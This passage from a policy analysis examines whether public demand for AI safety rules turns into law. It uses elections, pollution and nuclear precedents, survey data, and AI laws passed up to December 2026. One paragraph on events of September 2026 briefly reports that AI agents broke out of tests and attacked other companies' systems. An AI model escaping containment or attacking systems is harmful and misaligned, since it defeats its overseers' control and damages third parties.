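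The votes also don't show that people would pay for regulation. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says that towns will lose investment, jobs and tax revenue, so voters may have given something up. But voters who expect a ban to hold down their electricity bills are trying to save money. That motive is probably strongest among poorer households, which would make support for bans fall as income rises, even if demand for AI safety increased.

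Voters' general views of AI played some part in whether they would accept a data center in their community. Most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed a local data center, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

How much AI seemed to matter to voters in the elections for Congress depends on the question pollsters asked. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% called them the most important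 issue. It also cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centers ranked tenth of eleven issues.

Both figures can be right, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most considered the economy or the state of democracy the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

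The clearest sign that AI rarely decided votes is that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area but overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates, even where Democrats had campaigned on the issue. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign and won by about 5 points, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But President Trump was unpopular, and Democrats won across much of the country, so Brown might have won without the issue.

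The Cato Institute's state figures don't suggest a strong link with income, though three states are too few to draw a conclusion from. The share calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor was 57% in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi, the poorest of the three.

### What using AI reveals in poorer countries

People in some poorer countries, such as India and Nigeria, use AI heavily at work. They could still be worried about it, because people use a risky product when its benefits outweigh the risk, and the benefits may be larger where the alternatives are worse.

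Suppose two people would each pay $3 a month to avoid the risk of bad advice from an AI health service. One lives near a clinic, so the service is worth only $2 a month to her. The other lives in a district without a doctor, where it is worth $15. Only the second person uses it, though both are equally concerned. She would also gain more from a law that made the service safer, because only she is exposed to its mistakes.

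The privacy experiment fits this reasoning. People who had used the AI bid more for the label than people who had refused to use the AI, perhaps because the users expected to use it again. So using AI didn't mean placing a low value on protection.

People's use of AI can also change quickly while their preferences stay the same. Among participants in *PRISM-X*, daily use of AI chatbots rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. When they reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. They had written about how chatbots should behave, however, rather than about their concern over AI.

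People's use of AI is even weaker evidence of how much they worry about dangers that everyone shares. If a Kenyan shopkeeper stops using a chatbot, she loses its help with her accounts and makes the world no safer, so she has no reason to stop even if she is terrified of what the next models might do.

A better test would offer people in several countries two free versions of the same service, one faster and one less likely to give dangerous advice. The speed they gave up would show how much they valued their own safety, separately from how badly they needed the service.

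### Comparing richer and poorer people's behavior

The experiments and elections described here don't yet show how demand for AI safety, as measured by what people do, varies with income. The main results of the privacy and game experiments compare participants by what they knew or risked, not by what they earned. Ballots are secret, so the Ohio results can't show how people with different incomes voted.

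Some of the data could support a first comparison by income. Erlei and colleagues recorded participants' income ranges, so their data could be used to test whether richer people bid more for the label. Researchers could also compare the Ohio results with each town's average income, but a pattern across towns might not hold for individuals (the ecological fallacy), and the effect of electricity bills would also complicate the comparison.

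An experiment could come closer by having people vote with real money at stake. Researchers could randomly give each of 100 participants $5 or $20 and tell them there is a 40% chance that everyone will lose $4. The group would then vote on whether everyone should pay 50 cents to halve that chance, which would reduce each person's expected loss by 80 cents. The result would bind everyone, so nobody could leave the cost to others.

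If the participants with $20 voted yes more often, extra money would have raised demand for shared protection. A windfall isn't the same as a lifetime of higher pay, and losing $4 isn't much like an AI accident. But varying the 50-cent price would show how much each group was willing to pay, which people's purchases and election results can't show.

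## How public demand turns into regulation, and what earlier technologies show

Governments sometimes fail to pass safety laws that most voters want, and sometimes pass ones that few asked for. Whether public demand becomes law depends on who presses for the rule, who opposes it and how much attention the danger gets. Pollution and nuclear power have longer records than AI, but only the nuclear polls measure what people wanted. Most of the evidence on pollution concerns income, emissions and the dates of rules.

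### Routes from opinion to law

Elections are the most obvious way for public demand to turn into regulation. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. That year the Greens, who had long opposed nuclear power, became the strongest party in a German state for the first time, partly because of the accident, according to Vogt (2012). The federal government appointed a commission to work towards ending nuclear energy quickly.

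Elections are less likely to produce a rule that voters favor but consider a low priority. In 2026, for example, some Americans opposed data centers but still voted for their usual party. Elections may even delay such a rule. In *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, Lovely and Popp (2008) studied when countries first limited pollution from coal-fired power plants. No country in their analysis adopted its first limit on sulfur dioxide in a year when it elected its executive. Lovely and Popp had expected governments to care more about campaign contributions when an election is near.

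A disaster can also lead to regulation by making a rule's supporters care enough to press for it, even if it changes few minds about whether the rule is a good idea. But deaths don't guarantee a law. In 1924, American refinery workers making the lead additive for petrol went violently insane and died. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts or regulators had any influence.

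Organised groups can press officials directly or go to court, and neither requires a majority of voters. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the federal environmental agency in 1972, and in *Global phase out lead gasoline succeeds* it presents the lawsuit as the start of its long campaign against leaded petrol. Its account naturally emphasises its own work. Another reason for American officials to act was that lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollution.

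Industries organise too. In Lovely and Popp's model, a government weighs the welfare of the whole country against contributions from a coal lobby, which cuts them by a dollar for each dollar of profit that a rule destroys. The government then adopts a rule only if

α × benefit to the public > cost to the industry

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on welfare. Suppose a rule would cost the industry $60 million, and α is 0.5. If the public values the rule at $100 million, the government refuses it, since half of 100 is less than 60. If a richer public values it at $150 million, the government adopts it. Higher willingness to pay can therefore produce a law even when politicians are no more honest.

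Governments also copy each other's laws, and the date of a copied law is weak evidence of what people at home wanted. Eastern European countries that wanted to join the European Union had to meet its environmental standards, and they passed stricter limits on nitrogen oxides than their incomes would have predicted. The Philippines limited sulfur dioxide before 1980, much earlier than other equally poor countries, because of close ties with the United States that included environmental aid.

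### The public as a thermostat

Laws also change demand. In the model that Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed, people behave like a thermostat that calls for heat only until the room is warm enough. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people prefer, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want. Wlezien applied the model to American opinion on government spending. After spending rose, people's appetite for further increases fell, and after cuts it grew.

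This makes it risky to compare a country that has regulated AI with one that hasn't. In the invented example below, 0 means no rules and 10 means very strict ones.

| Country | Preferred strictness (P*) | Current strictness (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country with an AI law | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Poorer country without one | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A pollster who asked whether the government should do more, less or about the same would find much greater demand in the poorer country, although people in the richer one want stricter rules. People who tend to agree with any statement wouldn't inflate the results of that question, but it measures R. To compare P*, pollsters have to describe the same law in both countries and ask whether people want it in force. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey statement that AI "requires regulation" comes closer to measuring P*, though some Germans may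 have read it as a call to add to the EU's rules.

If support for more regulation falls after a country passes a law, the law may have satisfied people. If the richer country raised its strictness from 7 to 9, R would drop from 1 to −1, and polls would show that the public wanted less regulation even though its preferred level of strictness hadn't changed.

The thermostatic model applies only if people notice what the government does. Soroka and Wlezien (2010) argue in *Degrees of Democracy* that politicians can learn little from the public's stated preferences if those preferences don't adjust to policy. People are probably less likely to notice a reporting requirement for AI developers than a large rise in defense spending. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) revises the model for issues that divide the parties, on which people can respond to which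 party governs. If AI regulation divides the parties, demand for it could fall when a party that favors it takes office, before that party has passed any rules.

### Testing whether demand comes first

A survey taken after a law passes can't show that public demand produced the law. Researchers need several earlier rounds with the same wording to check whether support rises before laws pass (a lead) and how it changes afterwards (a lag).

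Suppose the share of people who want stricter rules rises from 50% to 58% to 66% over three years, a law passes, and the share falls to 55%. This fits a government that responds to voters and a public that, like a thermostat, wants less additional regulation once rules tighten. If the share instead stays at 50% for three years and climbs to 65% after the law, the law or the campaign for it probably changed opinion. A rise before the law doesn't prove that officials responded to voters, because a single accident can both raise support and prompt officials to act on their own.

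*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2017) provides much of the data such a test requires. It combines public surveys, news reports, editorials, legislation and parliamentary records for 12 democracies from March 2011 to March 2013. Because the data begin with the accident, they are better for tracing the effects of a shock than for showing how demand builds up without one.

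With many countries, researchers can use a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country is to adopt a rule in a given period if it hasn't already:

h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(βx)

The variable x is a characteristic of the country, and β measures how strongly x affects adoption. The baseline h0(t) is the adoption rate for a country with x = 0, and it can change over time, for example as a rule becomes fashionable. If x counts doublings of income and β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the adoption rate by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

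So if a country has a 4% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, an otherwise similar country with twice the income has a 6.6% chance, and one with four times the income has a 10.9% chance. If those yearly chances held for a decade, the three countries would have a 34%, 49% and 68% chance of adopting the rule at some point. Even a fairly strong effect of income would therefore leave many rich countries without the rule and many poor ones with it.

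Researchers could test the effect of demand by adding each country's public support for regulation in the previous year to the model. If support predicted adoption, and adding it shrank the effect of income, then income probably affects adoption partly through demand. Nobody has comparable yearly polls on AI rules from dozens of countries, so for now a model of AI laws would have to rely on income or on scattered measures of worry.

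Leaving out countries that haven't yet regulated makes regulation look faster than it is. Suppose six countries become able to regulate at the same time. Three do so after 2, 4 and 6 years, and the other three still haven't after 10. The average delay is 4 years among the adopters but at least 7 across all six. A hazard model avoids this error by counting every year in which a country could have acted. In this example, there are 3 adoptions in 42 country-years, or about 7% a year. Without the three countries that never acted, there would be 3 adoptions in 12 country-years, or 25% a year.

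It is harder to tell whether public opinion led to a law when the government shapes that opinion. If officials plan a law and spend two years warning the public about the danger, support will rise before the law passes and appear to have caused it. Similarly, where the government promotes AI as the way to grow rich, low support for limits may reflect the government's message.

Income may also be a proxy for administrative capacity. Richer states have more inspectors, laboratories and trained lawyers, so they can write and enforce rules that a poorer state can't, even if both publics want them equally. Controlling for government effectiveness only partly solves this problem, because effectiveness tends to rise with income. The date a law was adopted can also be misleading if the law wasn't enforced. Many communist countries in Eastern Europe had strict environmental laws that they didn't enforce,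 which is one reason Lovely and Popp counted only rules adopted there after communism.

### What happened to pollution as countries grew richer

The growth models that predict a turn to safety are based on the shape of the environmental Kuznets curve. In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air quality with GDP per person in many countries, and found that some pollutants rose with income at first and then fell. In the conventional version of the curve, pollution stops rising when income reaches $5,000 to $8,000 a person, according to Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002). They report that some policymakers in developing countries took this as advice to grow first and clean up later, and that critics rejected both the advice and the curve.

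The evidence for the turning point is weak. Deacon and Norman (2004) point out in *Is the environmental Kuznets curve an empirical regularity?* that support for the curve comes mainly from comparing rich and poor countries, not from following individual countries as they grew. In *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Levinson (2000) describes a reanalysis in which updated data and slightly different equations changed some of the original results dramatically. The margins of error were wide enough to allow a curve of almost any shape. Levinson defends a more modest claim, that pollution can fall while an economy grows. As the United States economy grew between 1979 and 1992, sulfur dioxide fell at the 22 monitoring stations that operated throughout the period.

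Cleaner air doesn't necessarily show a demand for laws, either. Levinson cites a study that found the same rise and fall for smoke inside homes, where a family can protect itself by changing how it cooks. Rich countries may also clean up partly by moving dirty production abroad, and today's poorest countries would eventually have nowhere to send theirs.

Leaded petrol is closer to a test of regulation. In *Factoring the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Hilton and Levinson (1998) studied 48 countries over 20 years and treated lead pollution as the amount of petrol burned times the lead in each gallon. For example, a country that burns 10 billion gallons with 2 grams of lead in each emits 20,000 tonnes of lead. If it doubles its driving but cuts the lead to 0.1 grams per gallon, it emits 2,000 tonnes. A limit on lead can therefore reduce pollution even as people get richer and drive more. Hilton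 and Levinson concluded that government action, such as taxes and bans, seemed to be behind much of the decline.

They also found a rise and fall with income, peaking at about $11,000 a person in one version of the analysis and $4,000 in another. García Callejas (2006), in *The Automotive Lead Kuznets Curve*, objects that they left out trade and the number of cars, and didn't check whether income and lead merely happened to trend over the same years. The objection is reasonable, and the two peaks are too far apart for either to be used to predict when a country will regulate.

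Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Leaded gasoline phase out*. Countries that started phasing it out later usually finished faster, probably because they could learn from those that started earlier.

### Why poorer countries regulated sooner

Lovely and Popp found a similar pattern in the rules for coal plants. Apart from the Philippines, the countries that limited sulfur dioxide before 1980 had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per person, in 1995 dollars. Countries that adopted limits between 1980 and 2000 did so at lower and lower incomes, without first becoming as rich as Japan or the United States had been when they adopted theirs.

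Income still mattered among countries at a given time. Lovely and Popp fitted a hazard model to data from 39 countries, leaving out the six early adopters when they analyzed sulfur rules. Each increase in income equal to 10% of the sample average raised the adoption rate by about 36%. By that estimate, a country with average income would adopt at 4.7 times the rate of a similar country with half that income (1.36^5), much more than the 1.65 in the invented example.

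Later adopters could buy equipment that pioneers had already developed. Lovely and Popp measured this technology by counting patents, and found that in countries open to trade, more of it made regulation more likely. Openness also discouraged regulation, because companies that compete with imports can't easily pass the cost of a rule on to customers. By the early 1990s, the stock of patents had roughly doubled from its 1980 level, and better access to technology began to outweigh this effect. Most of the low-income adopters regulated after that point.

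Cheap technology did less to spread the strictest rules. Mostly rich countries adopted limits on nitrogen oxides tight enough to require expensive equipment, though Indonesia and several Eastern European countries did too. Income had a detectable effect on these limits, but access to foreign technology did not. Counting the countries that have a rule, without considering how strict it is, can therefore make poor and rich countries look more alike than they are.

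Lovely and Popp used income, not opinion data, as a stand-in for how much people value clean air. That is plausible, but income could equally reflect administrative capacity. Their index of political rights had no significant effect on sulfur rules, which counts somewhat against the idea that voters' demands drove adoption, although an analysis of about 30 countries could easily miss a moderate effect.

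### Opinion and policy after Fukushima

*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) uses a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan, from March and April 2011, within weeks of the accident. Support for nuclear energy fell more in countries closer to the accident and in those that were building reactors. Press freedom and whether a country already had nuclear power made no clear difference. The survey had no earlier round, so people had to recall their earlier views, and some may have adjusted their memories to fit their new opinion.

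By May 2011, 62% of people across 24 countries opposed nuclear power (The Conversation, *Fukushima's positive legacy*, 2013). Just over a quarter of these opponents said the Fukushima accident had influenced them, and this share ranged from 10% in Sweden to 66% in South Korea (NucNet, *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima-Daiichi, says global survey*, 2011). So about 16% of people opposed nuclear power at least partly because of Fukushima, and about 46% for other reasons.

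Later that year, GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) reported that across 12 countries with working reactors, 39% of people wanted to keep the existing plants but build no more, and 30% wanted to close them all as soon as possible. Asking only whether people opposed nuclear power would have combined these groups, though the second wanted a much more drastic policy.

Much of the shift against nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster didn't last. NS Energy reports that a later Ipsos MORI poll found support had risen in 21 of 24 countries since the poll taken just after the disaster. Net support had risen by 36 points in the United States but fallen by a further 10 in Japan. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, a study of polls from 1996 to 2016, finds that treating the accident as a single shock explains little of how opinion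 changed in different countries.

Governments reacted very differently to Fukushima. Germany and Japan made major policy changes, while Britain made essentially none, according to *Climate policies after Fukushima*. In 2013 the British government was hoping for 16 gigawatts of new nuclear plants, while Germany, Italy, Belgium and Switzerland were turning away from nuclear power. All of these countries are rich, so national income can't explain the difference.

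Past opposition explains more of it. German nuclear power had been in decline for over three decades before the Fukushima accident, as Uekoetter (2012) stresses, and an established party was ready to benefit from the alarm. The accident probably hastened a change already under way. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, long after opinion in most countries had begun to recover. A brief rise in public concern can therefore have a lasting effect if a government acts during it.

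### A danger that crosses borders

Sulfur and lead are useful precedents for AI harms that a country can reduce on its own territory, such as chatbots encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves. A country that regulates gets most of the benefit, and its neighbors can copy the rule. Lead is also a warning about harm that builds up slowly and invisibly. Getting rid of lead took decades of research and lawsuits, even after the public knew that workers had died.

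Carbon dioxide is a better guide to a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Levinson notes that emissions kept rising with income, though ever more slowly, and were predicted to peak only at incomes far above any realistic level. This is probably because countries free-ride on each other's cuts. Several rich countries have reduced their emissions since Levinson wrote in 2000, but global emissions are well above their level then. Similarly, even if people in rich countries are willing to pay for protection from dangerous AI, their governments may do little unless other countries join in.

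The coal rules suggest how standards for AI developers might spread. Ready-made tests and monitoring tools would make a law easier to copy, as scrubbers did for sulfur. But while a poor country with a coal plant gets cleaner air by copying a coal rule, a country with no large AI developer gains little by copying a law on developers. It therefore matters most whether the countries with the leading AI companies act. Countries that mined more coal tended to regulate later, which is discouraging. In one version of the analysis, however, each extra percentage point in a country's share of world exports raised the rate of adoption by 41%, possibly because large exporters can pass some of the cost on to foreign customers. The United States and China might be able to pass on some of the cost of AI rules in the same way.

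Fukushima is useful evidence of how an accident abroad changes public opinion, but much weaker evidence about a danger that arrives without smaller accidents first. If people could not recover from the first serious loss of control over an AI system, public alarm would come too late to produce a law. Warnings can sometimes alarm the public without an accident, as those from inside the AI industry did in September 2026. Nobody yet knows whether alarm without visible victims lasts as long as alarm after a disaster. Courts are unlikely to step in early, since judges generally want to see someone who has suffered harm or is about to. Regulation before an accident would therefore depend mainly on organised groups and on governments willing to act on a risk before it has hurt anyone.

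## Whether AI laws have followed public demand

The countries where people most want AI safety regulation weren't the first to pass it. China's rules for generative AI took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release, although Chinese respondents gave safety less weight than people in the six other countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. Britain, where respondents gave safety the most weight, has no general AI law. Public alarm seems to have influenced the timing of some rules, most clearly in California, but experts and officials had usually worked out their contents earlier.

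### When twelve places regulated

The table lists each place's first binding rules on AI in general, generative AI or the most powerful models. It leaves out narrower laws, such as the US federal law of May 2025 against publishing sexual deepfakes.

| Place | Income group | Early opinion data | First broad binding rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High | 2017, careful management | AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
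| United Kingdom | High | 2017, careful management | None | Existing regulators apply existing law |
| United States (federal) | High | 2018, careful management | None | Voluntary accord, bills in Congress |
| California | High | 2018, national poll | SB 53, signed September 2025 | In force, stricter bills drafted |
| New York | High | 2018, national poll | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
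| South Korea | High | 2022, need for regulation | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan | High | 2022, need for regulation | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 | In force, without penalties |
| China | Middle | 2022, need for regulation | Algorithm rules, March 2022; generative AI rules, August 2023 | In force, no single AI law |
| Peru | Middle | 2019, worry only | Law 31814, July 2023 | In force, detailed rules since January 2026 |
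| Brazil | Middle | 2022, need for regulation | None; Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Still a bill in August 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Middle | 2019, worry only | AI law, signed November 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Middle | 2019, worry only | AI law, passed December 2025 | In force since March 2026 |

Richer places didn't consistently regulate earlier. China and Peru had AI rules before the EU's AI Act took effect, while the UK and the US federal government still have no general AI law. The table can't show how often middle-income countries regulate, because Peru, Brazil, Kazakhstan and Vietnam were included for having passed AI laws or come close. Most of the roughly one hundred middle-income countries have done neither.

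The laws also vary widely in strength. Peru's 2023 law mainly set out principles for promoting AI, and detailed duties came only with a later decree. Japan's law imposes no penalties, and Japan relies on evaluations that the government conducts or publishes rather than requiring developers to have their models evaluated, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Japan therefore has very little binding regulation of AI safety.

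Some of the most demanding proposals come from poorer countries. The same study finds that bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and one in high-income Chile, would make developers evaluate their models, assess large-scale risks and report incidents. Among the places it covers, only the EU already has all three requirements in law. The study raises the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries write stricter rules, but could not test it. This is plausible because a country with few AI developers gives up little by regulating them. Bills that haven't passed also impose no duties on anyone, so they are weak evidence of what a government would accept.

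### Rules that came before mass use

The European Commission proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Most Europeans had not yet used generative AI, so the proposal can't have been a response to their experience of it.

In March 2017, the EU's Eurobarometer survey found that 88% of Europeans agreed that robots and AI require careful management. When GovAI put a similar statement to Americans in June 2018, 82% agreed. The EU later passed a broad AI law and the US Congress did not, but a six-point difference on a question that mentioned no cost seems too small to explain why.

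Experts influenced the Act's early contents more than the public did. A group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the 2021 proposal grew out of several years of work by officials and specialists. Public attention mattered more later. According to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, the original proposal had no provisions for general-purpose AI models, and negotiators drafted a chapter on them after ChatGPT became popular. That chapter is the part of the Act most like California's SB 53.

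China fits the idea that public demand drives regulation even less well. Its government doesn't face competitive elections, and its people weren't especially worried about AI. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, run by Gallup for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, only 9% of people in China expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next 20 years, compared with about half in Latin America.

The Chinese government had its own reasons to regulate AI. *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025) argues that it wants to keep AI from disturbing social order without falling behind Western competitors. Some of its rules govern what chatbots may say about politics, which isn't safety in the sense of preventing harm to the public. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), China has since added rules on labelling AI-made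 content and changed its cybersecurity law to cover AI.

An unelected government can still respond to public opinion, for example because it fears unrest. But public demand for safety is unlikely to explain early rules in a country whose people gave safety so little weight in December 2025. The public's preference for rules made by governments suggests only that there was little resistance to the government's rules.

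In Britain, strong public support for AI rules and a winning party's promise to introduce them did not produce the promised law. Britain had the highest support for an independent AI authority in the 11-country survey described in Social Europe. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but its government then chose a lighter approach, as Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complains in Global Government Forum.

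Among the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germany (through the EU) and China have broad binding rules on AI. Germany ranks second and China last for how much people prefer safety to innovation. The test is imperfect because the survey came after the rules, and people's answers may have adjusted to them. But adjustment alone seems unlikely to hide a strong link between public demand and regulation.

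### Rising concern and no federal law

The longest series of comparable survey answers comes from the US. The share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Nearly all of the rise came soon after ChatGPT's release. Pew found 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023, and the share has changed little since.

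Federal policy at first moved in the same direction. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when about half of Americans were still mainly concerned about AI. His administration then issued orders and a plan that emphasised innovation and national leadership.

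In December 2025 Trump went further and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Federal policy therefore tightened and then loosened, while public concern rose by 13 points and stayed at that level. The change of president explains the reversal much better than public opinion does.

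Congress has resisted loosening AI regulation as well as tightening it. Senators voted 99–1 against a broad ban on state AI laws, despite lobbying by technology companies for a single national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that combined safety requirements with limits on state regulation. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check their compliance every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, for three years states could not regulate how AI models are built. A voter who wanted stricter rules could sensibly support or oppose this bill, depending on what she expected her state to do, so members of Congress couldn't work out how to vote on it from even a perfect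 poll on "AI regulation".

According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, 41% of Americans think federal AI rules won't go far enough, while 27% think they will go too far. The same report says only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country covered, compared with an average of 54%. Low trust gives politicians an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't show that voters want inaction, since people may distrust the government because it has done too little.

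Since 2024, concern has risen from 40% to 55% among Americans aged 18 to 34 and has stayed level or fallen among older people, the Pew Research Center reports. The national average has therefore remained stable. Young Americans are less likely to vote, so politicians may feel less pressure from this increase than from the same increase among pensioners.

Worry about AI has also risen among young people in places with an AI law. The share of Swedes under 35 who are mainly concerned rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, although the EU's AI Act was already in force. Concern among young people also rose in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The Swedish rise is only weak evidence against the thermostat model, which predicts that regulation satisfies demand, because worry isn't the same as demand for rules and most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI, which the EU decided to postpone, hadn't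 yet begun to apply.

### The European postponement

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring now have until December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, and makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The Omnibus did not repeal these duties, but people have less protection until they apply.

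There is little sign that the public asked for this. In April 2025, researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents generally opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe.

Respondents also had to pick the three aspects of life that regulation should protect. Human rights came first in all six countries. National security came second in Denmark and the Netherlands, and economic well-being came second in the other four. Innovation ranked lower, though many respondents in Japan, South Africa and the United States chose it.

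The Omnibus conflicts especially with respondents' views on high-risk AI. They tended to agree that the law should regulate only high-risk AI, which would leave most systems alone, but the EU delayed the high-risk duties.

Still, AlgoSoc's survey has limits as evidence against the Omnibus. It included only two EU countries and took place 15 months before the amendment took effect. Its questions did not cover whether companies and regulators should have more time to prepare, which was a large part of the official case for delay. AlgoSoc also reports that many people were ambivalent about how AI should be regulated, so a government can reasonably doubt that they will vote against it over a compliance date.

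European officials had changed their priorities well before the Omnibus. AlgoSoc points out that the Commission's 2025 plan for AI mentions innovation 62 times in 25 pages and barely mentions fundamental rights except in connection with the AI Act. AlgoSoc attributes the change partly to pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and partly to France and Germany, which wanted rules that were friendlier to business.

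The Omnibus also made the law stricter in one way, by adding the ban on nudification apps. People can more easily picture the victim of a faked nude photograph than someone harmed by a missing conformity assessment, so politicians could expect credit for the ban and little blame for the delay.

### What changed after September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September 2026, and his warning caused alarm. AI agents had already broken out of tests and attacked other companies' systems. The three months after his resignation are close to a natural experiment on whether sudden alarm leads to law, because the US federal government, California and the EU all faced the same news. So far, California has moved furthest, the federal government has chosen voluntary commitments, and the EU has kept its postponements in place.

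#### California

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to have outside audits and a "kill switch," and clarified their legal liability. Several of those developers had fiercely opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which required transparency instead. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened that law too.

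Ten days after Coxon's resignation, Newsom ordered officials to study several of the measures he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. A week before the order, he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for independent organisations to assess AI and a state register of AI auditors (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The alarm can help explain the order, but it can't explain why lawmakers passed the two bills, because California's legislature ends its regular session in August and so had passed both before Coxon resigned.

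The officials reported in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their recommendations, which include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap companies' use of AI to build more powerful AI.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state might also assign auditors to companies, because auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

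None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would order agencies to start preparing for them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put independent verification and shutdown powers into law.

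Politicians may have started to pay attention to existing demand for regulation, rather than responding to a rise in demand. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the recent incidents. He is campaigning for the plan and doesn't name the poll, but the figure is close to what national polls found. If it is right, majority support alone hadn't been enough to get mandatory testing. The incidents and the alarm made the issue urgent, and officials could build on the vetoed bill.

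Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, may also have wanted to contrast himself with Trump. He might have reacted to the cyberattacks even if the public had ignored them. The sequence of events fits a response to public opinion, but one governor's decisions aren't enough evidence to tell these motives apart.

#### Washington

The federal government responded to some of the same dangers without passing binding rules. In June 2026, before the autumn's alarm, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess powerful models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control in the accord: monitoring of models, an internal team to check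 the monitoring, outside auditors, and a board committee to review their reports.

These resemble some of California's proposals, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm notes that federal enforcers have been more active than the accord suggests, since the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies under existing consumer law.

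Voters seem to want more than the accord, which created no agency. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a poll published just after the signing, in which 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. That reading is generous, because few people put AI first when they voted. Members of both parties have nevertheless formed a caucus on AI safety. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the June draft, is reworking a bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

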